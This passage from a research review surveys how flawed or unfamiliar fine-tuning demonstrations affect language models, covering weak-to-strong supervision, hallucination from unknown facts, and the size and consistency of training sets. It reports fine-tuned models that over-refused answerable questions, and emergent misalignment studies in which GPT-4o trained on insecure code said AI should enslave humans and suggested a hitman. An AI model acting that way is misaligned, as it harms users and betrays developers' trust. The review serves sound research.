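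Giving mismatched traces to only some of the mazes, however, lowered accuracy in tests with a smaller set of 50,000 examples. Accuracy then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that consistency mattered more than meaning, and *Position* (2025), an essay from the same research group, suggests that a model may just need a consistent pattern to fit. This resembles the argument for a uniform set. If it holds for assistants, a few careless examples among careful ones could be worse than a whole set with the same fault.

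There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The paths in these examples were always correct, so the model always learned from a right answer. A model trained from scratch also has no pretrained knowledge that learning a format could bring out, so its success is not direct evidence for or against the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The paper's own test on a pretrained model is less favourable. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 mazes with the traces written in English. On the familiar type of maze, every version scored at least 98%. On mazes with long corridors, the model scored 99.3% after training on correct traces, 78.2% after training on paths alone and 76.6% after training on swapped traces. All three greatly improved on the untrained model, but only correct traces did better than paths alone. The paper considers this broadly consistent with its main result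 because swapped traces improved on the untrained model. On grade-school mathematics, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) likewise reports results for swapped traces that fall between those for meaningless filler and a real chain of reasoning. The meaning of the traces seems to help pretrained models, at least on some problems.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Older evidence concerns wrong labels more generally. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, using small models supervising large ones as a stand-in. The OpenAI team fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then fine-tuned a much larger base model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling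 on its performance.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Reward models are trained on this task,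 so students tolerated errors least on the only task of the three that is used in training assistants.

The usual explanation is that the strong student model already represents the task well, so the labels only have to indicate which task it is. But Burns and colleagues found that students also copied errors. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some mistakes. In reward modelling, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its real accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. This fits the SFT loss, under which a perfect imitator reproduces its teacher's errors. With unlimited data, the PGR should therefore be zero, and any benefit depends on the student not fitting its labels completely.

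Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for another model to predict. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, though it did not help in every setting.

Later theory supports both claims. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student can outperform its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It attributes the main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective, and advises against training for too long. Training InstructGPT for sixteen passes over its demonstrations did improve human ratings, but its labellers were far better than GPT-3 at writing helpful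 answers, so the model had more to gain from imitating them closely.

### What carries over to answers written by people

Most of this evidence comes from long, machine-written traces on problems with checkable answers. Length matters a great deal because two data sets with the same share of faulty examples can have very different shares of bad tokens. Yu and colleagues' traces averaged 1,337 tokens, so if a trace of that length has one faulty step of 30 tokens, about 98% of the tokens that count toward the loss are still sound. Many of InstructGPT's demonstrated answers were shorter than 30 tokens. If such an answer gives the wrong capital city, there is hardly any sound reasoning around the error for the model to learn from.

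Who wrote the demonstrations also matters. *Shape of Thought* (2025) compared correct solutions written by people with traces from a stronger model that ended in wrong answers. Training on the flawed machine traces could produce better reasoning, which the paper attributes to their being closer to what the student model would already write. Traces that are easier for people to understand aren't necessarily better for training either. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) paired four kinds of trace with correct solutions. DeepSeek-R1's traces gave the best results for three of four models, although people rated them the least interpretable. Some of the apparent tolerance of errors may therefore come from the text's familiarity to the student model, an advantage that human demonstrations lack whether or not they are correct.

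Human errors may also be easier to copy than a small model's. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour prominently, which would make them more likely to imitate a human supervisor's mistakes than the experiments suggest. For example, a popular misconception appears many times in pretraining data, so it takes little further training to make a base model repeat it.

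This view is weakest when the model has no other source for the right answer. A model can still do arithmetic correctly after training on demonstrations with arithmetic errors, because it learned arithmetic in pretraining. But pretraining doesn't teach it how a particular company wants its assistant to treat a borderline request, or how much doubt to express about a diagnosis. Even on the narrowest reading of "format", SFT also selects whether the model complies, so labellers who misapply the company's policy will teach the model the wrong one, however well they write.

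## The view that flawed demonstrations spread beyond their subject

On the third view, flawed demonstrations often affect a model's answers on other subjects too. This makes the damage harder to find and correct than an error confined to one topic, such as a wrong refund policy. Fine-tuning changes parameters that the model uses for every topic, so a habit it picks up from answers about films can affect its answers about medicines. Researchers have proposed two mechanisms. Answers that go beyond the base model's knowledge may teach it to assert things it cannot support. A faulty answer may also be evidence about the sort of author who would write it, and the model could then take on that author's other habits.

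### Correct answers that the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the first mechanism in a 2023 talk, which The Decoder reported. He described the base model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on the graph. Suppose a demonstration gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars. The model already has that fact, so it learns only to output the correct answers it has stored. Suppose another demonstration gives *Solo* as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the graph lacks that fact, training still makes a confident title more probable. After many such examples, the model learns to produce a plausible answer whether or not it has stored a correct one.

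These demonstrations contain no factual errors. The problem is a mismatch between an answer and what a particular model knows, which labellers usually can't see. An answer that suits a large model may harm a small one. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca recipe, would learn to hallucinate more. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) had earlier argued that a model becomes overconfident when the demonstrator knows more than it does and underconfident when the demonstrator knows less.

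Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, stated the mechanism in terms of the loss. A model may be unable to learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can still reduce its loss by making a good blind guess for all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

Suppose a model gives the same distribution over answers to every unfamiliar prompt. The SFT loss on those examples is lowest when that distribution matches the overall proportions of the demonstrated answers. If a hundred demonstrations state the birthplaces of obscure people, the best distribution is spread across those towns, with no probability on "I don't know".

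Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In another, they were split evenly between B and C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards an even four-way split and the second towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. Nothing else in training differed, so the unfamiliar examples must have caused the difference.

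### Damage to facts the model already had

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked whether learning unfamiliar facts makes a model worse at recalling familiar ones.

The researchers first tested which questions the base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer. They wrote ten prompts with different worked examples for each question, and for each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 outputs per question. They classed a fact as HighlyKnown if the most probable answer was right under all ten prompts, MaybeKnown if it was right under only some, WeaklyKnown if only a random sample was ever right, and Unknown if no output was right. About 36% of the facts were Unknown.

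The researchers then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The sets contained short questions from Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?" The test questions concerned other facts, so the model had to rely on pretraining to answer them. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones. Its accuracy on development questions peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when it had fitted few of the Unknown examples, and removing them made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, the model had fitted all the examples, and the Unknown ones reduced its accuracy. By then, the accuracy of a model trained only on Unknown facts had fallen from 37.5% to 25.8% on the full test, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had always answered correctly.

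A simple linear regression summarised the pattern:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has fitted, and |D| is the size of the training set. A model that has fitted an entirely Unknown set should therefore score about 16 points lower than one that has fitted an entirely Known set. On seven kinds of question absent from training, the coefficients were smaller (3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs. The model became slightly worse at naming a company's founder after learning the locations of obscure places, which is the kind of spread the third view predicts.

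The results also complicate the superficial alignment hypothesis. Gekhman and colleagues agree that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. But training on MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts, although both sets had the same format. The choice of examples affected how well the model used the knowledge it already had.

These experiments used one model and very short answers, and the harm appeared after long training. InstructGPT was trained for sixteen passes over its demonstrations, well past the point where accuracy peaked in these experiments, but nobody has shown that accuracy peaks at the same point when answers are long and varied.

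In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes each (birth year, death year, major subject and university) and taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model some of these facts by continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model, by default for three passes through the data, with all the examples of one attribute replaced by facts about people it had never encountered. Accuracy on that attribute dropped by more than half for people the model did know. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes, but less than on real-world questions, probably because the training set still contained familiar examples of those attributes.

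A small number of unfamiliar examples was especially harmful when the dataset had no familiar examples of the same kind. When Dang and colleagues replaced a small share of one attribute's examples with unfamiliar ones and kept the familiar ones, accuracy declined gradually. When they also removed the familiar ones, accuracy dropped sharply, even at low shares of unfamiliar examples. Specialist datasets can contain this kind of material even when the demonstrations have no mistakes, for example when one expert writes the only demonstrations on a branch of tax law that the base model knows nothing about.

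### Does the model learn to guess, or does it forget?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage but challenged the usual explanation for it. They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points. When they left out the unknown facts, the model's accuracy ended at 96%.

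Kaplan and colleagues found that teaching a model unknown facts did more harm when the names in them resembled real ones, which suggests that the model was not simply learning to answer without knowledge. They taught it the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers did not reduce it by more than 4 points at any scale. Partly random names caused a reduction between the two.

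The researchers' explanation is interference in a shared memory. In their simplified model, each training step changes the score of answer y for an old fact by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

The k vectors are the model's internal representations of the new and old places, and the u vectors are directions that represent answers. Here a is the new fact's answer, ū is the average direction under the model's current prediction, and η is the learning rate. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, to the extent that the two places' representations overlap. A random identifier's representation overlaps with Milan's much less.

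This seriously weakens Gekhman's experiment as evidence for Schulman's argument. It does less harm to the argument itself, because Schulman predicted that the model would guess on questions whose answers it never had. Kaplan and colleagues measured whether the model still gave right answers that it used to give. A model could both forget through interference and learn to guess, and their test would detect only the forgetting.

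Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, came closer to testing the guessing. They split the answers in 3,468 crowd-written demonstrations from a public collection into separate claims and tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on each one. The model could not consistently recall about 21% of the claims that depended on knowledge.

They then built three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed in what share of the factual claims in the answers the base model knew. The researchers asked each trained model for 500 biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

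| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first refused often. Schulman's argument predicts this result, and interference between similar names doesn't obviously explain it. I estimate from the table that the first model made about 2,500 unsupported claims and the second about 6,500.

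The first model was more reliable, but it also made fewer true claims. Accuracy was almost as low with half-known demonstrations as with wholly unknown ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment covers one base model and the answers in the 0% set contained somewhat fewer claims.

### Learning to withhold answers

The same mechanism can work in reverse. A labeller writes "I don't know" because they don't know the answer themselves, but the base model may well be able to answer correctly.

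Kang and colleagues compared two models trained on equal numbers of "I don't know" answers to trivia questions. In one training set, these answers appeared only with questions that were unfamiliar to the base model. The resulting model answered familiar questions and increasingly abstained on unfamiliar ones. In the other set, the researchers assigned "I don't know" without regard to familiarity. The model trained on that set learned how often to abstain but had no way to learn when, so it abstained about as often on questions it could have answered as on questions it couldn't.

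Even well-aimed abstentions in the training data can reduce the number of correct answers. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the Unknown half of a training set as "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model trained on the original answers. Wrong answers fell much further, from 57% of all questions to about 22%, and many developers would accept that trade.

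Refusals can also spread to requests that need no facts. Becker and colleagues trained a model on answers rewritten to contain only what the base model could recall, or replaced with refusals when too little remained. On an instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. On one set of questions about real and invented things, its reported precision and recall imply that it refused about 47% of the answerable questions, compared with 24% after ordinary SFT.

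As a remedy, Schulman proposed using demonstrations to show the model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. A small test by Kang and colleagues supports this, provided the reward is right. They gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When the model also lost 3 points for abstaining, it guessed at unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored zero, it increasingly abstained, as it should, because a guess then gains points on average only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right.

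### Faulty answers as evidence about their author

A base model has learned from text by many kinds of author, and predicting text well involves inferring which kind is writing. The toy calculation for formats therefore applies to authors too. Suppose the odds are one to ten thousand that the answers come from a malicious programmer rather than a helpful one, and that a malicious programmer is three times as likely to give an unsuspecting user code with a security hole. Ten such examples multiply the odds by about 59,000, to nearly six to one that the programmer is malicious. Malicious people also give bad advice about money and medicine, so a model that imitates one would change its behaviour far outside programming.

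The context of the request matters on this account. If a user asks for vulnerable code to use in a lesson, a helpful programmer would write the same code, so it is not evidence of malice.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, after a first version was released in February 2025. Jan Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer contained a security vulnerability, without a comment or warning. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

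The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions outside the subject of its fine-tuning, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers for harm and coherence. Unexpectedly, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. It said that AI should enslave humans and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. This effect is called emergent misalignment. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

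Three control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. The effect also did not appear when the user in the training data explicitly asked for the same insecure code, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's perceived intent matters, not just the content of its answers.

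In a further experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences written by a model that had been instructed to be evil. The training data omitted that instruction but often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model again gave misaligned answers, mainly when questions were formatted like the training data.

### How far the insecure-code result reaches

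The rates vary a great deal. They were lower in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-4o, and some weaker models hardly showed the effect. Eight hand-picked questions are also weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. However, some of this variation makes the finding more worrying, because rates tended to be higher in more capable models, and asking for answers in a Python template raised them in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions could miss the problem.

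A stronger objection to applying this result to labellers is that every answer in the training set was bad in the same way, whereas ordinary labellers make scattered mistakes among mostly sound answers. Betley and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wang and colleagues in which at least 75% of the code had to be insecure before the effect appeared. The teaching control also shows that faulty content alone doesn't cause emergent misalignment. A mistyped date suggests a tired author more than a malicious one, so this mechanism gives little reason to expect broad harm from honest slips. Such harm is a greater concern when a vendor's staff knowingly submit unfinished work as finished.

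Most of the data sets are also at least partly synthetic. Wang and colleagues did find broad misalignment after training on incorrect answers written by people, but the misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherence, which makes it harder to tell whether a model is misaligned or just broken.

GPT-4o had already been through SFT and preference training, whereas first-stage demonstrations are used to train a base model. The new training might have only undone the earlier training, or relied on a contrast between good and bad behaviour that the earlier training had taught. To check, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the same secure and insecure code. The model replied to every question with code, so they embedded their questions in a small web application and looked for harmful content in what it wrote. After training on insecure code, the base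 model gave misaligned answers at a high rate, higher than that of the instruction-trained version in the same test. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

Earlier assistant training is therefore not necessary for the effect. The comparison of rates is less certain, because insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart in this setting. One output was a script that displayed "join my cult", which counts as both. The base model also never became a working assistant, because its demonstrations were all code. A closer test would mix insecure code into an otherwise normal set of first-stage demonstrations and then question the resulting assistant. The experiments on unfamiliar facts by Gekhman, Kang, Dang, Becker and their colleagues don't have this gap, because they all started from base models.

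## Whether a thousand good examples are enough

LIMA was fine-tuned on a thousand examples, and people often liked its answers as much as those of commercial models. It is harder to say what another fifty thousand examples would have added, because that depends on how one measures the result. In 2023 and 2024, several teams tested small fine-tuned models by asking a judge (a person or a stronger model) which of two answers was better, and by scoring the models on benchmarks with known answers. The two measures often gave conflicting results. The models tested are now long outdated, and open developers have since moved to far larger datasets.

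### LIMA's data on two kinds of test

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two MosaicML base models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters. They trained each on LIMA's data and, separately, on one of MosaicML's own instruction sets, which had 59,300 examples for the smaller model and 56,200 for the larger. MosaicML had built these sets with ordinary benchmarks in mind. Most of the answers were shorter than a paragraph, and many came from research exercises such as questions about a passage.

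LIMA's data improved both base models on a suite of 34 such benchmarks, but the larger sets improved them more. The smaller LIMA model scored lower on world knowledge, symbolic problems and reading comprehension. The larger one scored lower mainly on reading comprehension, and MosaicML's second set contained many reading comprehension examples. But when GPT-4 judged answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts, it preferred the larger LIMA model to its fully trained counterpart 60.7% of the time, and the smaller one 54.7% of the time.

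The size of MosaicML's sets doesn't explain their lead on the benchmarks. A random 1,000 of the 56,200 examples scored as well as the whole set, and for the smaller model a random 5,000 was enough. But size did matter when GPT-4 judged the answers. It preferred the larger LIMA model 79.5% of the time when the rival model had trained on only the random 1,000, so the other 55,200 examples improved the answers in some way that the benchmarks didn't measure.

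Jha and colleagues then added a random thousand of MosaicML's examples to LIMA's thousand and trained the larger model on the mix. On the benchmarks, it did nearly as well as the model trained on the full set. GPT-4 preferred it to the pure LIMA model 46.7% of the time, which is about even for a test of 300 prompts. For the smaller model they added 5,000 examples, and GPT-4 preferred the mix 65.1% of the time. The mix is therefore a good compromise for both models, but GPT-4 clearly preferred it to LIMA's data alone only for the smaller one. The team trained each model once, so nobody knows how much of these differences is due to chance.

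The answer depends on the test because the two tests measure different things. The LIMA models wrote longer answers with more bullet points. A judge who reads the whole answer can reward that, while a multiple-choice test checks only whether the model favours the right option. Jha and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 might simply prefer wordy answers, but they did not compare lengths. They repeated the comparison on 300 prompts from MosaicML's own test set, and GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA models, so LIMA's advantage didn't come only from testing on LIMA-style prompts.

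### Style that passes for ability

Human raters make the same mistake as model judges. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly from conversations users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. The researchers write that they were surprised at first by how good the models looked.

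They then tested the LLaMA models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers from Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained other copies on 6,000 questions and answers of that same kind, which ChatGPT had generated. The scores (in per cent) were:

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
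| 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. The broad data taught the models to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the imitation model did so 81% of the time after training on all 150 million tokens. A second sample from ChatGPT matched the first 83% of the time. Learning an authoritative tone took less data. GPT-4 found that tone in 57% of the base model's answers and in 99% of the imitation model's answers after 20 million tokens.

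The drop from 17% to 10% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test counts only exact matches and a model that has learned to answer conversationally can lose points without losing knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the drop to a mismatch between conversational data and the benchmarks. They also cited Schulman's warning that training a model on a better model's answers teaches it to guess, but their experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

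Their other finding is harder to dismiss. Crowd workers' ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added more imitation data of the same sort, but kept rising with larger base models. The style that the imitation models copied also included some behaviour a developer would care about. They produced less toxic text because they had picked up ChatGPT's habit of declining requests.

### How task scores grow

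A benchmark for one skill gives the clearest case for more data. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets for mathematics, code, instruction-following and questions that need several steps. Depending on the task, the largest set had between 2,700 and 15,000 examples. In each case, the score P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

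$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where a and b depend on the model and the task. A large b means that extra data adds little.

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve gives about 48% after 1,000 examples and 62% after all 7,500. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by 1.35. For code, b is 23.43 and the same increase multiplies the score by only 1.10. Whether a thousand examples are enough therefore varies a great deal from one skill to another, even for one base model. (The curve is a summary of a handful of points and can't hold for long: it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.)

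The team also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Most of the improvement in format came from the first 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training sets grew. The superficial alignment hypothesis describes the improvement in format well. The continued fall in reasoning errors does not clearly refute it, since a model could already have an ability and still need practice to use it reliably. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that critics have exploited undefined terms in the original claim by assuming that a model with a capability should reach its best score after very little training. The paper instead measures the length of the shortest program that gets a given performance out of a model, and reports that these programs are dramatically shorter after post-training. This redefinition may rescue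 the hypothesis, but a developer who wants correct arithmetic would still benefit from training on the other 6,500 examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues also held the number of examples fixed. They trained one Llama 3 8B model on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand GSM8K problems. The first solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. But GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, preferred the first model's answers 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24% of the time, so its preferences were useless for comparing how well the models solved these problems. On the multi-step questions, however, GPT-4o preferred the model trained for the task, which was also more accurate (36% against 21%).

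### The thousand longest answers

If judges reward elaborate answers, choosing demonstrations by length alone might work as well as careful curation. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from the machine-written Alpaca set. They compared Llama 2 7B models trained on this selection, on LIMA, on all of Alpaca, and on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had rated highest, as in AlpaGasus. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 1,030 new prompts.

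The model trained on the longest answers won 46.3% of comparisons with the LIMA model and lost 28.3%, with the rest tied. It beat the model trained on the thousand highest-rated examples by a much wider margin, 67.7% to 15.8%. But when the base model was Llama 2 13B, the LIMA model won 44.3% to 36.2%.

ChatGPT had given most of the longest answers a score of 3.5, so AlpaGasus, which required 4.5, would have filtered them out. A score for a single demonstration was a poor guide to what a model would learn from it.

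Length alone can't explain why GPT-4 rated the model trained on the longest answers above LIMA, because the two models wrote answers of similar length (225 and 212 tokens on average). For the other rivals, Zhao and colleagues blocked the token that ends an answer until the model had written 150 tokens, and GPT-4 still rated the model trained on the longest answers higher. This test is rather unfair to the rivals, since a model forced to continue after it has finished will probably ramble. Better evidence comes from people who were told to disregard length. They chose the model trained on the longest answers over the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons.

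The advantage over LIMA did not extend to benchmarks. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the base model averaged 53.1%, the model trained on the longest answers 54.1% and the LIMA model 55.9%. So selection by length rivals careful curation when quality is measured by a judge's ratings. The judge seems to have rated detail and organisation highly, and long answers tend to have both whether or not they are accurate.

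### What open developers use now

The large open recipes have settled on using more data, most of it machine-written. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that the later Olmo models build on, used 939,344 prompts for SFT. The researchers kept existing answers if a person or a leading model had written them, and otherwise had GPT-4o write new ones. They used Claude for about 35,000 programming problems.

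The recipe gives no overall breakdown of examples written by people and by models. Two of its sources consist of chat answers that people wrote for training. Hired experts wrote the 9,500 examples from No Robots, and volunteers wrote the 7,132 from OpenAssistant. Together they make up less than 2% of the total, but they are still larger than InstructGPT's entire training set. Another 89,982 examples come from FLAN, a compilation of older language-processing tasks. The team wrote 24 answers by hand and repeated each ten times.

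To find out what the parts contributed, the researchers retrained an 8-billion-parameter model with one source missing at a time:

| Source removed | Average score | Test that fell most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | |
| Users' conversations with GPT-4 | 58.9 | Chat answers, by a model judge: 12.4 to 7.5 |
| Safety examples | 58.0 | Safety: 93.1 to 74.7 |
| Exercises written for invented personas | 58.6 | Exact instruction-following: 72.8 to 53.6 |
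| Mathematics | 58.2 | GSM8K: 76.2 to 64.1 |

Repeating the full training with five random seeds gave averages between 59.8 and 60.1, so these drops are larger than chance variation. They are also narrow, because each source mostly supported its own skill, and the rest of the mix couldn't replace a missing source.

*Olmo 3* went further in the same direction. Its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on 2,268,468 demonstrations. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the reasoning and answers, including new answers to OpenAssistant's prompts that replaced the ones people had written. For some sources, programs checked the results by running code against test cases or verifying that an answer met the constraints in its prompt.

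The team chose its mix by starting with 100,000 reasoning examples and adding up to 100,000 from one other source at a time. Chat prompts raised the average score from 39.2 to 44.2, and instruction-following exercises raised it to 45.9. The exercises also raised the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 52.4 to 64.1. They are very unlikely to have taught the model that much academic knowledge. It more likely learned to answer in the way the test required, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

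The researchers trained their SFT model on more than two million examples. When they trained the finished model further on reasoning by Qwen3 32B, it got worse, and they concluded that learning from imitation was close to saturation. The thousand-example reasoning sets of 2025 are consistent with this, since they were used to train a model that had already been through instruction training.

The companion set, for models that answer without a visible reasoning trace, has about two million examples, and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* still used it in October 2026. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that 302,406 of the examples come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, and 227,579 teach tool use. OpenAssistant accounts for 7,132 prompts, or a third of one per cent.

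The first stage of these open models therefore no longer relies on a modest set of human-written answers, though companies that keep their data private may do things differently. In the open recipes, people still write prompts and choose and filter sources, but a labeller's occasional mistake is now less of a concern than a recurring flaw in the model that wrote half a million answers. The Olmo team had to remove examples with systematic errors inherited from a handful of teacher models, such as mentions of other developers and reasoning that contained large amounts of Chinese or reflected Chinese political values.

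### Number, variety and quality

The phrase "a thousand good examples" combines three claims, and few experiments test only one of them. Testing the number alone requires shrinking a set while keeping its composition the same. *Tulu 3* did this and found that the average score kept rising up to the full 939,344 examples, with large improvements on GSM8K. As the data grew, the score fell on one test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. In MosaicML's experiment, by contrast, a model trained on a random thousand examples had matched one trained on the full set. The difference is probably due to the tests, because MosaicML's mostly required a choice or a few words, whereas GSM8K requires a worked solution.

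The number of examples can also overstate how varied the training data is. Olmo 3's main mathematics source has 752,997 examples, but each prompt appears about sixteen times with newly sampled solutions, so there are roughly 47,000 distinct problems.

The cleanest test of answer quality kept the same thousand prompts and changed only the answers. Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT criticise each of their longest answers and write a better one with the same content. Training on the new answers instead of the originals raised Llama 2 7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, from 3.2% to 6.0%. Its average on the knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 54.1% to 56.4%, slightly above LIMA's. But ChatGPT could improve accuracy, detail and structure together, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the errors had done.

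In a small set, covering more skills leaves fewer examples for each. If a developer divides a thousand examples equally among ten skills, each skill gets a hundred, which is about what Raghavendra's models needed to learn a format. On the fitted curve for Llama 3 8B, though, a hundred arithmetic problems give a score of about 36%, compared with 48% for a thousand and 62% for the full set. The assistant would look competent at all ten skills but fall well short of what its base model could do in several of them.

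## Whether differences between writers do harm

Labellers who all write correct, readable answers can still differ in layout, length, approach, or when they refuse a request. On the small-set view these differences are a defect, which is why LIMA's team wrote answers in one shared tone. But a model that imitated its demonstrations perfectly would reproduce the same mix of answers, all of them good. Testing whether the variety does harm requires changing how similar the answers are while keeping their content fixed.

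### The same prompts answered three ways

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) came close to doing this in *SCAR*. They started with human answers to LIMA's prompts and to coding questions from Stack Exchange, and had GPT-3.5 write two more sets of answers. In one set, it rewrote each human answer and kept the meaning. In the other, it answered the prompt without seeing the human answer. The researchers dropped prompts where the rewrite was much more or less predictable than the original, which left 407 of LIMA's prompts and 944 coding questions.

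They measured two kinds of consistency. The first, linguistic form, covers sentence structure, punctuation, layout and function words such as "the" and "however". Their main measure is the number of different function words in an answer divided by the total number, and a set is consistent if this ratio varies little between answers. The second, which they call instructional surprisal, concerns content. Asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 reliably offers merge sort or quicksort, while people's suggestions extend to oddities like Stooge sort. The researchers measured this with perplexity:

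$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

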